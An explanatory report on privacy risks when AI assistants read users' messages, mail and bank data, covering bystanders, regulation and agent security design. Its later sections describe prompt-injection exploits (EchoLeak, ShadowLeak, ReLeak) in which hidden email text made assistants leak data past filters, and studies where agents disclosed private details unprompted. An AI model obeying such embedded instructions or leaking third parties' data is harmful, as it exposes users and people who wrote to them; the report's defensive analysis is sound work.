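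The quiz app is a precedent for third-party access to messages. In April 2018 Facebook told affected users that a small number of people who logged into the app had also shared their own messages, which could include messages from friends. The FTC's list of the data the app collected doesn't include messages.

Still, the plugin shares data on a smaller scale than Facebook did. Thousands of developers could copy friends' profiles from Facebook in bulk, while the plugin sends parts of one person's archive to one company when that person asks a question. Newton's remark no longer holds for whose data is at risk, but the plugin does not give OpenAI a copy of everyone's messages.

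When someone gives a plugin access to their messages, nobody asks or tells the other people in the thread. One member of a group chat can expose what everyone in it has written, so the risk to each member grows with the size of the group. If one person in twenty uses such a plugin and Ben is in a chat with seven others, the chance that at least one of the seven uses it is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30 percent, assuming their choices are independent.

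Paul Walsh, a security and privacy expert, told Sataua that the plugin was one of the most dangerous things he had seen in technology and compared it to spyware. He accepts that it doesn't break Apple's encryption, which protects messages as they travel between devices. But he objects that another company can read a message once it arrives, and that the people who write to him would never know.

Dave Richardson, chief technology officer of the mobile security company Lookout, thinks "spyware" is "a little too strong". Spyware usually takes data without permission, but this feature is off until the user grants access. He agrees that the feature brings "significant risk" to a channel that people have regarded as secure.

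Richardson is right about the usual meaning of the word, since Ana knows what she has installed. Walsh's comparison better describes Ben's position. Ana could always have sent someone a screenshot of Ben's message, but she would have had to choose that message herself. With the plugin, she gives access once, and software then selects from years of messages each time she asks a question.

### Gmail

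Google has much more control over outside access to Gmail because apps normally reach it through an API. Google's present rules followed a scandal in July 2018, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported that employees of Return Path, an email marketing company, had read about 8,000 private emails to help train the company's software. The users had given Return Path's apps access to their inboxes, but few would have expected a person to read their mail.

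That October, Google published the results of Project Strobe, a review of outside developers' access to its users' data. The review had found a bug in the social network Google+ that let apps read profile details that a user's contacts had shared with that user but not made public. Facebook had exposed the same kind of data, although Google said it had no evidence that developers had misused what they could read. Google decided to close the consumer version of Google+. From January 2019, it also allowed apps to read Gmail only for certain purposes, such as running an email program, backing up mail or helping the user work.

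Google has since added rules on AI. The main requirements affect bystanders as well as the person who connects the account:

| Subject | What Google requires of the developer | What it means for Ben's emails to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Use mail only to provide or improve features that the user can see; no sale and no advertising | The limits cover his words as well as hers |
| Reading by staff | Only if the user agrees for specific messages, or for security, legal or certain internal reasons | Ana can agree without asking him |
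| Security | An independent assessment at least once a year if the mail passes through the developer's servers | A careless company is less likely to leak his mail |
| AI training | No training of general AI models on the data | His mail should not help train a model for other people |

These rules apply to outside assistants too. OpenAI's older Gmail tools request "gmail.modify", which Google classes as a restricted scope, the category with the strictest requirements. With some exceptions, OpenAI promises not to train general models on data from connected Google apps, a promise that closely follows Google's rule. So if Ana has a personal account with training switched on, OpenAI may be able to train on Ben's texts from Apple Messages but generally not on his emails from Gmail.

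Google's limit on use works less well for assistants than for the apps of 2018. The developer of an app that unsubscribes people from newsletters would struggle to justify reading a letter from Ben. An assistant's purpose is to answer whatever Ana asks, so almost any email could be relevant. The rule still bars using her email for advertising and general training, but it barely limits what the assistant reads.

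The security assessment tests a company's software and servers against general security standards, so passing it is weak evidence that a model will ignore instructions hidden in an email. Google also can't see what happens on OpenAI's servers, but it can withdraw access to Gmail if it learns of a violation. Apple can't do this in the same way with Messages.

Apple's mail service gives less precise access. OpenAI announced plugins for iCloud Mail and Calendar on 27 October 2026, for users on every ChatGPT plan, in its release notes, *Versioonimärkmed* (2026). To connect them, users must create an app-specific password, according to Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI Adds iCloud Calendar and Mail Plugins and Dot Texting*. Apple generates this separate password for one outside program. Ana can cancel it without changing her main password, which avoids one of the problems that led to access tokens.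 However, she can't limit it to specific permissions, such as reading mail but not sending it.

### Bank accounts

In 2026 OpenAI also began to let ChatGPT users connect their bank, credit card and investment accounts through Plaid, a company that links people's accounts to outside financial apps. The Record's *Experts warn of privacy risks* reports that the connection covers more than 12,000 financial institutions. OpenAI offered the feature first to ChatGPT Pro subscribers and said it eventually wanted everyone to have access. OpenAI also said that more than 200 million people a month were already asking ChatGPT about money.

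ChatGPT can show a user's spending, subscriptions, upcoming payments and investments, but it can't move money through this connection or see full account numbers. As with other connected apps, disconnecting an account doesn't delete past conversations. Users also have to separately erase "financial memories", the details about their goals and finances that ChatGPT has saved.

Read-only access is much safer than letting an assistant make payments, but it still makes the user's assistant account an attractive target. Diana Kelley, chief information security officer at the AI security company Noma Security, told The Record that someone who took over a ChatGPT account could get a combined picture of its owner's balances, debts and spending. Previously, a thief would have had to break into several accounts to learn as much.

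Bank records also contain information about other people. If Ben repays Ana for a hospital taxi and writes "clinic" in the reference, Ana's bank records link his name to his treatment. Her regular transfers could reveal who her landlord is or which relative she supports. Ridhi Shetty of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, noted that such data can reveal a person's relationships even without full account numbers, and that OpenAI's announcement didn't address whether the company might use the data for advertising.

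In October 2024, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) adopted a rule that would have largely settled the advertising question. The rule, issued under a law that gives people access to their own financial data, required banks to share current account and credit card data, free of charge, with companies that customers had authorised. Those companies could collect, use and keep only what they reasonably needed to provide the service the customer had asked for. Targeted advertising and selling the data did not count as part of such a service.

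The customer's authorisation would last no more than a year unless they renewed it. If it lapsed or the customer withdrew it, the company would have to stop collecting data and delete what it no longer needed for the service. Facebook's 2019 order also included annual renewal. OpenAI's directory rules, by contrast, don't require developers to delete data when someone disconnects an app. The rule didn't cover most investment accounts, so it would have applied to only part of what ChatGPT can see.

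Banks sued over the rule, and after the change of government in 2025 the CFPB first argued that its own rule was unlawful and then decided to rewrite it. In October 2025 a federal judge in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the rule until the bureau finished reconsidering it. The largest banks had been due to comply by mid-2026. While the judge's order stands, people who connect a bank account to ChatGPT have to rely on general consumer and financial privacy laws, the companies' own policies, and contracts between the banks and Plaid.

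| | Apple Messages | Gmail | Bank accounts through Plaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the assistant gets access | Reads a database on the Mac | Google's API | Plaid's connection to the bank |
| What the access covers | The whole disk, though OpenAI says it reads only relevant messages | The mailbox | Balances, transactions and investments, view only |
| Limits on the AI company's use | OpenAI's own policies and general law | Also Google's developer rules | Also contracts; a judge has blocked enforcement of the CFPB's rule |
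| Who can cut off the company | The user; Apple only by changing how Macs work | The user or Google | The user, the bank or Plaid |
| Notice to other people in the data | None | None | None |

### Showing your own mail to a helper

In all three cases Ana agrees and data about Ben moves, as on Facebook, but there is a good argument that mail is different from a friend's profile. Ben chose to write to Ana, so she received his words lawfully and can keep them. Most people would see nothing wrong with Ana asking her sister to read her a letter or having a secretary sort her post. If that is acceptable, she should be able to let a software assistant see her mail too.

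Part of this argument would also have excused Facebook. Ana could already see Ben's birthday on his profile, so the reminder app was arguably just a tool for reading it. This is convincing for the reminder app because it used the birthday for Ana's benefit, but not for the quiz app, which collected friends' likes for SCL's benefit rather than the installer's.

So the argument depends more on whom the helper is working for than on how Ana got the message. When ChatGPT finds the dates of a holiday in Ben's message, it does a task for Ana that Ben would probably expect her to do herself. The argument fails when OpenAI uses the message for its own purposes, such as training a general model or choosing advertisements. A secretary who copied Ana's letters to build a separate business would wrong Ben as well as Ana. The Canadian appeal court's reasoning on friends applies here too, since Ben had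 no way to know who would receive his words or why.

The campaign group Privacy International raised a related concern about ChatGPT's earlier connections to mail and calendars. In *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, it asked what happens to "your family's data, or your employer's data" and noted that ChatGPT could save some of the connected data in its memory. A saved note can outlast the task that justified reading the message, and the model may later use it for something unrelated.

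The comparison with a secretary also gets weaker as more people use the same assistant. A secretary sees one person's post, but if thirty of Ben's friends connect their mailboxes to ChatGPT, one company processes the emails he sent to all thirty, even if he has never had an account with it. There is no evidence that OpenAI combines them into a profile of Ben, but he can't check whether it does or disconnect his friends' mailboxes.

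Some relationships carry a stricter duty of confidentiality. In *Is AI Reading Your Attorney-Client Text Message?*, the American law firm Holland & Hart raised the possibility that a client or lawyer might expose their messages by connecting the plugin. Conversations between lawyers and clients are normally protected from disclosure in court, but people can lose that protection by sharing them with an outsider. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that a defendant's exchanges with Claude had no such protection, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy gave him no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. The ruling doesn't settle whether letting an assistant search old messages would forfeit the protection, because it concerned what the defendant himself had typed. A journalist's source or a patient who texts a doctor would have similar reasons to worry.

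### Household use under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity", so Ana can search Ben's old messages to plan a holiday without sending him a privacy notice. According to its preamble, the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for such activities, so OpenAI can't use Ana's exemption.

Ana can lose the exemption too. In 2003 the EU's Court of Justice refused it to Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had published details about her colleagues on a website. In 2014 the court refused it to a Czech man whose home security camera also filmed the street. If Ana runs a business from her mailbox, the exemption won't cover her customers' messages, and she will have duties of her own to those customers.

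OpenAI needs a legal basis for processing Ben's data, and Ana can't consent for him. The most likely basis is "legitimate interests", which requires OpenAI to have a lawful purpose, need the data for that purpose, and show that Ben's interests don't outweigh its own. Finding a holiday date for Ana should generally pass this test. Training a general model on Ben's private message would be much harder to justify. In a December 2024 opinion on AI models, European regulators wrote that the test should consider what people can reasonably expect, and Ben could hardly expect his message to be used for training.

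The regulation also normally requires a company to inform people when it gets their data from someone else, unless this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. OpenAI would probably rely on this exception, since it would otherwise have to identify and contact everyone who had written to Ana, which would mean processing more of their data. The company would still have to take suitable steps to protect these people, such as publishing the information it would otherwise have sent them.

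Health data is harder to justify using. If Ben mentions that he has just left hospital, OpenAI needs one of a short list of special justifications in addition to legitimate interests. The obvious one is Ben's explicit consent, which OpenAI doesn't have. Regulators are unlikely to treat every such message as a violation, because a reading that strict would also cause trouble for ordinary email services, which store what people write about other people's health. But the requirement is still a strong reason for an assistant not to save the information in memory.

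European regulators have dealt with a similar problem in banking. EU law requires banks to open payment accounts to licensed outside companies when a customer asks. In guidelines from December 2020, the regulators' joint board called people like Ben, who appear in someone else's transactions, "silent parties". A company may process their data as needed to serve its customer, but it generally may not reuse the data for another purpose without their consent or a law that permits it.

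This is close to the distinction between a helper that works for Ana and one that works for itself. It also avoids having to get consent from everyone who has ever sent her money, which would be impractical. The guidelines cover payment services, not messages, but the same approach would suit a mailbox. Ben still wouldn't know that an assistant was reading his words, but the limits on using them would apply whether or not he found out.

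### Rival assistants

Strict rules on access can also protect a data holder's own products. Apple has Siri and Google has Gemini, so both companies compete with the other assistant developers that want access to their users' messages and mail. A rule that keeps ChatGPT out of Gmail would protect Ben's privacy, but it might also push Ana towards Gemini.

Apple would find it hard to stop the ChatGPT plugin on privacy grounds. The Next Web points out that changing how Macs grant access to the message database would also break other legitimate software. Apple is also suing OpenAI over trade secrets, according to MacRumors, so even a well-founded privacy restriction could look like retaliation.

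The cost of Google's security assessment could shut out small developers. When Google introduced the requirement, it estimated the cost at $15,000 to $75,000 or more. OpenAI can easily afford that, but a small developer with a better idea for sorting email might not be able to. Banks can similarly shut out developers by charging for data. In September 2025, JPMorgan Chase and Plaid agreed that Plaid would pay for access to customers' data. The CFPB's rule would have prohibited such charges.

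The EU addresses this conflict in its Digital Markets Act, which imposes duties on the largest platforms. Companies that control certain operating systems must give rivals free access to the same features that their own services use. They may take measures to protect the system's security and integrity, but only if these are strictly necessary and proportionate.

Apple has argued that the law endangers privacy. In December 2024 it said that Meta had made 15 requests for access to its technology, and that granting them all could let Meta read every message and email on a user's device. In March 2025 the European Commission ordered Apple to open several iPhone features to other companies' devices, including the one that shows notifications on a smartwatch. Apple objected that notifications can contain private messages and challenged the decision in court. Its concern is real, since a watchmaker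 that receives Ana's notifications also receives Ben's words. But Apple's own watch receives them too, so privacy does not require a complete ban on rivals if they could meet the same standards.

In January 2026 the Commission opened six-month proceedings to specify how Google must give rival AI services access to the Android features that Gemini uses. It is also pursuing a competition case against Meta, which had barred general-purpose AI assistants other than its own from WhatsApp's interface for businesses. In February the Commission took the preliminary view that this probably broke EU competition law and said it intended to order Meta to restore access while the case continued. The case concerns whether people can talk to a rival assistant through WhatsApp, not whether the assistant can read their other chats.

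These actions don't give OpenAI a general right to people's messages or mail. The Commission decided in 2023 not to apply the Digital Markets Act to Gmail, and in 2024 it decided the same about iMessage. It hasn't designated the Mac's operating system either. Google can therefore still set the conditions for reading Gmail, subject to general competition law.

A company could make its privacy rules more credible by applying them to its own assistant. Google could subject Gemini's use of Gmail to the same independent assessment and training limits that it imposes on outside developers, and publish the results. Apple could create a permission that covers only the conversations a user selects, and require Siri to ask for it too. ChatGPT could then find a date in one of Ana's threads without access to her whole disk, and Apple could not easily withdraw rivals' access to Messages without also withdrawing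 Siri's.

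## What changes when a model, not an app, holds the access

A Mac permission that covered only the conversations Ana selects would limit what ChatGPT can read, but not what it does with those conversations when it uses her other apps. Facebook designed its controls for app-level access, in which each app receives only the data its own permissions cover. An assistant has model-level access, in which one model reads data from all the connected apps and determines what to pass to each.

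### Five connections and twenty paths

Suppose Ana connects her mail, calendar, notes app, workplace chat and travel service to an AI assistant, and the model can read data from each and send data to each. She has approved five connections, and each permission screen named one service and described what the assistant could do there.

If the five were apps on a social network, the travel service could not see her mail unless she gave it permission. An assistant usually doesn't keep its sources separate in this way. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design of agents (assistants that carry out tasks by calling tools), in which the model reads every tool's reply as part of one text. Anything the model has read from her mailbox is therefore still in that text when it writes to the travel service.

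Data can therefore move from any of the five apps to any of the other four, which gives 5 × 4 = 20 possible paths. With n apps there are n × (n − 1) paths, so a sixth app would add ten more. A single request to the travel service might also combine data from one or more of the other four apps, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible combinations, or 75 across all five destinations.

The 20 paths are the transfers that Ana's permissions don't rule out, and only a few might ever become leaks. She connected the apps because she wants to use some of these paths. For example, the assistant uses the path from mail to travel when it finds the holiday dates in Ben's message and books a hotel.

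Taking away an app's ability to store or send things helps less than one might expect. To search the notes app, the model has to send it search terms, and those can contain something from Ana's mail. So even if only the mail and the travel service could store or send things, there could be more than 2 × 4 = 8 paths.

The paths can also change without Ana doing anything. *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту?* (Antipov, 2026) reported that a third of the connectors for Claude and ChatGPT had changed their permissions within six weeks. Some of those changes may have been trivial, but one app that gains the ability to send can open four new paths.

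### What the model puts in a request

Version 2 of the Graph API protected Ben because it gave apps no way to request his birthday. A tool call has no comparable limit if it includes a free-text field. The 2024 tests of custom GPTs suggested that the model would supply nearly anything that the developer asked for and the user had mentioned. A model that can also read mail, files and chats has far more data it could send, so its judgment about what is relevant matters more.

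*Capable but Careless* (2026) tested that judgment in fifteen computer-use agents, which operate programs on a screen much as a person would. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to send a colleague the list of office supplies. The agent has the user's shopping list open and includes personal items in the message, although nobody has tricked it into doing so. Twelve of the fifteen agents disclosed something unsuitable in more than half of the scenarios, and the average was 67.9 percent.

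The researchers used an automated system to find scenarios that would put agents under stress, so their average isn't an everyday leak rate. The differences between agents are more informative. Among agents about equally good at completing tasks, the leak rate varied by more than 80 percentage points. More capable agents don't automatically leak less, but a developer can evidently reduce an agent's leaks without making it much less useful.

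### Facts that no single record contains

A permission covers a kind of data, such as calendar entries, but can't specify what someone might infer by combining a calendar entry with an email. Kogan needed survey answers from hundreds of thousands of people to train his algorithm before he could infer personalities from likes, whereas a language model can draw many such conclusions just by reading.

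*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to note the date of an appointment. In another conversation, the user mentions the programme code used to book it. A third conversation contains a public directory entry explaining that the code stands for counselling at a particular clinic. None of the three reveals much alone, but together they show that the user is going to counselling at that clinic on that day. If the user later asks for a packing list for the appointment, the assistant may mention the counselling.

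The researchers invented 288 cases like this. In each one, the full history revealed a sensitive fact that no single conversation revealed and that the final task didn't require. They tested six memory systems, each of which stored the conversations and retrieved parts of them for a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. The model was instructed not to volunteer private facts. The researchers counted a case as a disclosure if at least two of three answers stated the whole secret. This happened in 5.9 to 13.9 percent of cases, depending on the memory system, and in 22.9 percent when the model received the complete history.

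LangMem had the lowest leak rate more because it often failed to retrieve the necessary facts than because the model left the secret out of its answers. It retrieved those facts in only about 60 percent of trials, while A-Mem, which had the highest leak rate, always retrieved them. When the facts did reach the model, the six systems' rates were much closer, with the secret appearing in 10.8 to 14.4 percent of answers.

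Yang and colleagues also removed the clues that linked one record to another but kept all the sensitive values they were checking. Removing the clues alone could change whether the model disclosed the secret, so a filter that only looks for sensitive words would misjudge the risk. The main results come from a small model that completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks. A stronger model might disclose less, or it might be better at connecting the clues.

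### Text that acts as an instruction

Ana's request and a stranger's email both reach the model as text. Prompt injection works because the model cannot reliably tell that the first is an instruction and the second is only something to read. Willison (2025) explains that a system is vulnerable when it combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. A mailbox alone supplies the first two, because it holds Ana's private messages and anyone can write to her.

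EchoLeak, a flaw made public in June 2025, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's mail, chats and files. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and leak data without the employee clicking on anything. Aim Labs (2025), the team that found the flaw, wrote that it exposed any data in Copilot's context and that no administrator setting could have prevented it. According to the case study *EchoLeak* (2025), the attack got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions and used a Microsoft web address that Copilot was allowed to contact. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* reported that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers.

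ShadowLeak was a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web or a user's inbox and writes a report. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how a single email could make the tool send inbox data to an attacker if the user had connected Gmail and allowed browsing. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so a company watching its own network would not have seen the leak. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 and OpenAI patched it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025).

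ShadowLeak worked without any app exceeding its permissions. The user had let ChatGPT read Gmail and use the web. Neither permission covered sending the inbox's contents to a stranger, but together they made it possible.

In September 2026, Check Point Research showed that one ChatGPT account could get data from another. ChatGPT runs code in isolated containers, one for each account, but TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that containers belonging to different accounts could exchange messages through a shared internal service. The victim first had to use a prompt or open a shared conversation that the attacker had prepared. ChatGPT then fetched the victim's email through the connected Gmail account and passed it to the attacker, while answering the victim's question as usual. According to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026),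 the only visible sign was a label that appeared beside the answer after ChatGPT had read the mail.

The newest case is from 3 December, when Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presented three more ways to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with an email that nobody has to open. Some of the researchers behind ReLeak had also found EchoLeak. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the data could leave through an image that Copilot displayed, a document it created, or code it ran. All three methods used features that made Copilot more useful.

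| Case | Assistant | What could leak | How the company closed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (June 2025) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Anything in Copilot's context | A fix on Microsoft's servers |
| ShadowLeak (September 2025) | ChatGPT Deep Research | Gmail messages | A patch by OpenAI in early August, before publication |
| Shared internal service (September 2026) | ChatGPT | Conversations, files and data from connected apps | OpenAI shut the service down |
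| ReLeak (December 2026) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Confidential work data | Three fixes on Microsoft's servers, from 17 September to 15 November |

*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) described a Copilot flaw that exposed emails, login codes, meeting details and company files after one click. *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026) reported a similar leak in Rovo, the software company Atlassian's assistant, through a crafted link. *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (Check Point Research, 2026) reported that a malicious custom GPT could have taken its users' data through a hidden connection. OpenAI had fixed that flaw by 20 February, according to *ChatGPT Issue Could Have Enabled Silent Data Leakage* (Security Point Break, 2026).

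Security companies found most of these flaws, and they sell protection against them. The flaws were real, since Microsoft and OpenAI changed their systems in response. But Aim Labs knew of no affected customers, and Simonovich's company, Cato Networks, knows of no real attacks with ReLeak. This is somewhat reassuring, but a victim would have had little chance of noticing a leak like ShadowLeak.

Each repair closed one route by which data could leak, but did not give the model a reliable way to distinguish data from instructions. Faisal reports that Microsoft's filters against injected instructions failed to stop any of the three ReLeak attacks. OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, according to Ofonagoro's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim’s Session* (2026). Even ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, a stricter setting meant to limit such leaks, needed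 a fix on 18 September 2026, according to Capstone Technologies Group's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Bypass Exfiltrates Chats Without User Interaction*.

### Data that stays after the user disconnects an app

After Ana disconnects Gmail, she still has to delete the chats and memories that draw on her mail, and she may not know what to look for. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites studies in which ChatGPT users liked being remembered but only partly understood what the assistant had stored.

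An attack can persist in a model's memory. If the model saves a sentence from a malicious email as a note, it may treat the note as trustworthy weeks later, after Ana has deleted the email. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes an August 2026 exploit that planted text in Copilot's lasting memory. Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) counted four attacks on agents in ten days in July 2026, including "poisoned memory".

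Training a model on user data is harder to reverse than storing the data. A user can delete a chat, but nobody can simply remove one email from a trained model. The FTC ordered Kogan to delete his algorithms entirely, but deleting a model that a billion people use would be a much more drastic step.

The large assistant companies have mostly tried to keep connected data out of training, but they draw the line in slightly different places:

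- **OpenAI** follows the user's training setting on personal accounts, except for data from connected Google apps.
- **Anthropic** announced in August 2025 that consumers could choose whether it trained on their chats. It keeps those chats for up to five years if they agree and normally for 30 days if they don't. It excludes raw content from connectors, unless the user copies it into the conversation.
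- **Google** said in January 2026, when it let Gemini draw on people's Gmail and photos, that it did not train directly on the inbox. It did train on limited information such as prompts and Gemini's replies.

A rule that covers only raw content misses the assistant's replies, which can contain the same information. If Ana asks what Ben wrote and the model answers that he has just left hospital, the rule covers Ben's email but not the answer, which is part of the chat. A company could also exclude every reply that draws on connected data from training, but it would lose some of its most realistic training examples, since people use the assistant for real work in these conversations.

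### Planning before reading

Most defences against prompt injection try to make the model better at spotting attacks, through training or filters. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which attacks got past twelve such defences and defeated a combination of two others every time. A filter that catches 99 percent of malicious emails is weaker than it sounds, because an attacker can keep sending new ones.

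Debenedetti and colleagues took a different approach in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their system, CaMeL, assumes that the model will sometimes believe a malicious email and tries to ensure that this does no damage. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) outlines how it works:

1. One model sees only the user's request. It writes a plan in the form of a short program, such as "find Ben's latest message, extract the dates, search for hotels on those dates".
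2. A second model reads the untrusted text and extracts what the plan needs. It has no tools, so it can't send anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before every tool call.

If an email told the assistant to forward Ana's bank statements, only the second model would read it, after the plan was complete, and that model can't forward anything.

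CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test in which agents handle invented mail, bank accounts, travel bookings and office chats while attackers plant instructions. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's performance on the tasks themselves as comparable to that of an undefended agent. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss from designs of this kind at up to 30 percent of tasks. Both descriptions could be accurate, because the 30 percent figure is a worst case.

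The loss comes from tasks that nobody can plan in advance. If Ana says "do everything on my to-do list that is due today", the assistant has to read the list before it knows which tools it needs. CaMeL also faces practical obstacles. It writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that features of Python make it hard to analyse a plan beforehand and guarantee where information will go.

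### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and keeps them attached as a program uses the data. *SPA* (2026) applies this method to assistants that keep working from one request to the next. It distinguishes confidentiality labels, which record who may see the data, from integrity labels, which record whether the data is trustworthy enough to influence what the assistant does.

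When a model combines data, the result gets the stricter label. Anything based partly on untrusted text is untrusted. For confidentiality, only people who may read every source may read the result. Suppose that Ana and Ben may read Ben's message, and that Ana, Ben and Ana's sister may read a family calendar. A summary of both then gets the label

{Ana, Ben} ∩ {Ana, Ben, sister} = {Ana, Ben}

and the assistant may send it to Ben but not to the sister.

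Kolluri and colleagues let a tool send data out if the call passes either of two tests. The first is that the assistant decided on the call without having read untrusted text, and the second is that every recipient has the right to read the data. If both tests fail, the software blocks the call or asks the user. These checks run in ordinary code, so persuasive text in an email can't override them.

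The drawback is that Ana has to approve a harmless hotel booking. The assistant has read Ben's message, which counts as untrusted because it came from outside, and the travel company is not allowed to read that message, so the booking fails both tests. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, avoids some of these interruptions by hiding the message from the main model behind a placeholder. A separate model without tools reads the message and returns only a date in a fixed format, which leaves little room for an instruction.

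FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Under the same strict rules, it completed 8 percent more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16 percent more with the stronger o1. With the rules switched off, its extra machinery reduced performance by 6.3 percent and some attacks succeeded.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier tests made labels look too expensive. Those tests compared an agent that had to follow the rules without any help with an undefended agent that could act freely, although a real product without labels would ask the user to approve every risky action. They therefore counted approvals. These are their results in AgentDojo with the model o3-mini:

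| Design | Tasks completed without any approval | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic agent with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia, their new system | 59.1% | About 17 |

Prudentia does better because the model is given the rules and can plan around them. Prudentia can also prompt the user to vouch for a document once. If a trusted colleague emails Ana a list of ten jobs, she can approve the email instead of each of the ten actions.

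In a second test, on imitations of GitLab and Reddit, attackers diverted the basic agent in 14.6 to 61.1 percent of cases, depending on the site and the model. None succeeded against Prudentia, which needed no approvals. But the tasks suited Prudentia, because the agent only had to post a comment or vote for a post and never had to read what strangers had written. No attacks succeeded in AgentDojo either, but only on the assumption that a person would notice and reject every malicious request that reached them.

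The guarantee has other limits. Both Microsoft teams assume that the tools are honest, so neither system would have detected the Postmark package that secretly copied every email. The first of Kolluri and colleagues' two tests also lets an assistant that has not read untrusted text send almost anything. Labels used in this way protect Ana from attackers, but if her own notes mention that she has lost her job, an assistant that unwisely tells a restaurant about it would break no rule.

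Labels also become less useful the more the model reads. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that nobody can yet tell which inputs influenced which part of a model's output, so the software has to assume that every output carries the labels of all the inputs. After a morning's work across five apps, everything the assistant writes would count as untrusted and secret, and every call would need approval. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests softer labels that estimate how much of each source is in an output. These would reduce the interruptions, but because estimates can be wrong, they would lose the certainty that was the main attraction of labels.

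### Judging whether a disclosure fits its setting

To catch indiscretion, an assistant has to judge whether a particular disclosure is appropriate. Much of the research uses contextual integrity, the idea that sharing information is acceptable if it follows the norms of the setting it came from. Ben can expect Ana to tell a restaurant that he avoids dairy, but he would not expect her to mention his hospital stay. Both facts concern his health and may come from the same message, and a permission for "mail" does not distinguish between them.

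Current models apply these norms unreliably. The agents in *Capable but Careless* leaked in most scenarios, and the model Yang and colleagues tested revealed secrets it had been instructed not to volunteer. The norms themselves are also uncertain. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* cites a survey of 300 ChatGPT users who judged whether a disclosure was appropriate more by safeguards, such as removing names, than by the recipient's trustworthiness. An assistant that relied mainly on the recipient's reputation would often make different decisions than these users would.

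An attacker can also manipulate a model's judgment, unlike a label, by inventing a situation in which the disclosure seems proper. The two methods therefore work better together. Code can enforce the limits that apply in every situation, and the model can choose what to leave out of the requests that remain.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) presents one of the newest designs. In rough outline, code intercepts each outgoing call and compares its destination and content with the records the agent has read. If the recipient is unknown, the code calls a separate checker before releasing sensitive records. The checker receives all the records that might have influenced the message, so it can detect a secret that the agent has paraphrased or encoded. A filter that receives only the outgoing text would probably miss it.

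### The case for a single checkpoint

This kind of design is possible because everything passes through one place, which is also the best argument for model-level access. An assistant company can inspect each request before sending it, and can remove a detail, ask the user or refuse. Facebook had no comparable way to check what happened to data once its API had released it to developers.

The assistant can also make broad access unnecessary for other apps. Suppose a travel service needs the dates of Ana's holiday, which are in her mail. With app-level access, it would need permission to read the mailbox, and its developer could keep a copy of everything in it. With model-level access, the assistant reads the mail and the travel service receives two dates and the name of a town. If Ana uses ten such services, one company besides her mail provider has access to her mail instead of ten.

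Better records are another advantage. Facebook lacked logs of Kogan's requests, but an assistant company can log every tool call, as OpenAI already does for some business customers. If an app turned out to be selling data, the company could tell each user exactly what the app had received.

Repairs are quicker too. Microsoft fixed the ReLeak flaws on its own servers, so its customers didn't have to install anything. By contrast, deleting the Postmark package from its registry didn't protect people who already had a copy.

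These substantial advantages answer much of the worry about the twenty paths, because the number of paths matters less if one piece of software checks them all than if Ana has to watch each one. But the leaks show how easily data can bypass the checkpoint. An image, a saved document and a shared internal service all carried data out of assistants without an ordinary request to a connected app. A checkpoint covers only the routes its designers thought of, and each new feature can add another.

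The checkpoint also doesn't protect data from the company that runs it. OpenAI can stop a travel service from receiving Ben's message, but it has to process the message to do so. Someone who finds another flaw like the one Check Point demonstrated could reach all five apps at once. Once the checkpoint lets data through to a developer's server, the assistant company has no more control over it than Facebook had over Kogan's copy.

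Full logs would add another copy of Ben's words, which Ana would have to remember to delete and Ben would not know about. But an investigator could still work out which users a dishonest app had affected from a log that recorded only the time, the app and the types of data in each request. The company could keep the exact wording for a few weeks, long enough for Ana to check what the restaurant had learned about Ben, and then delete it.
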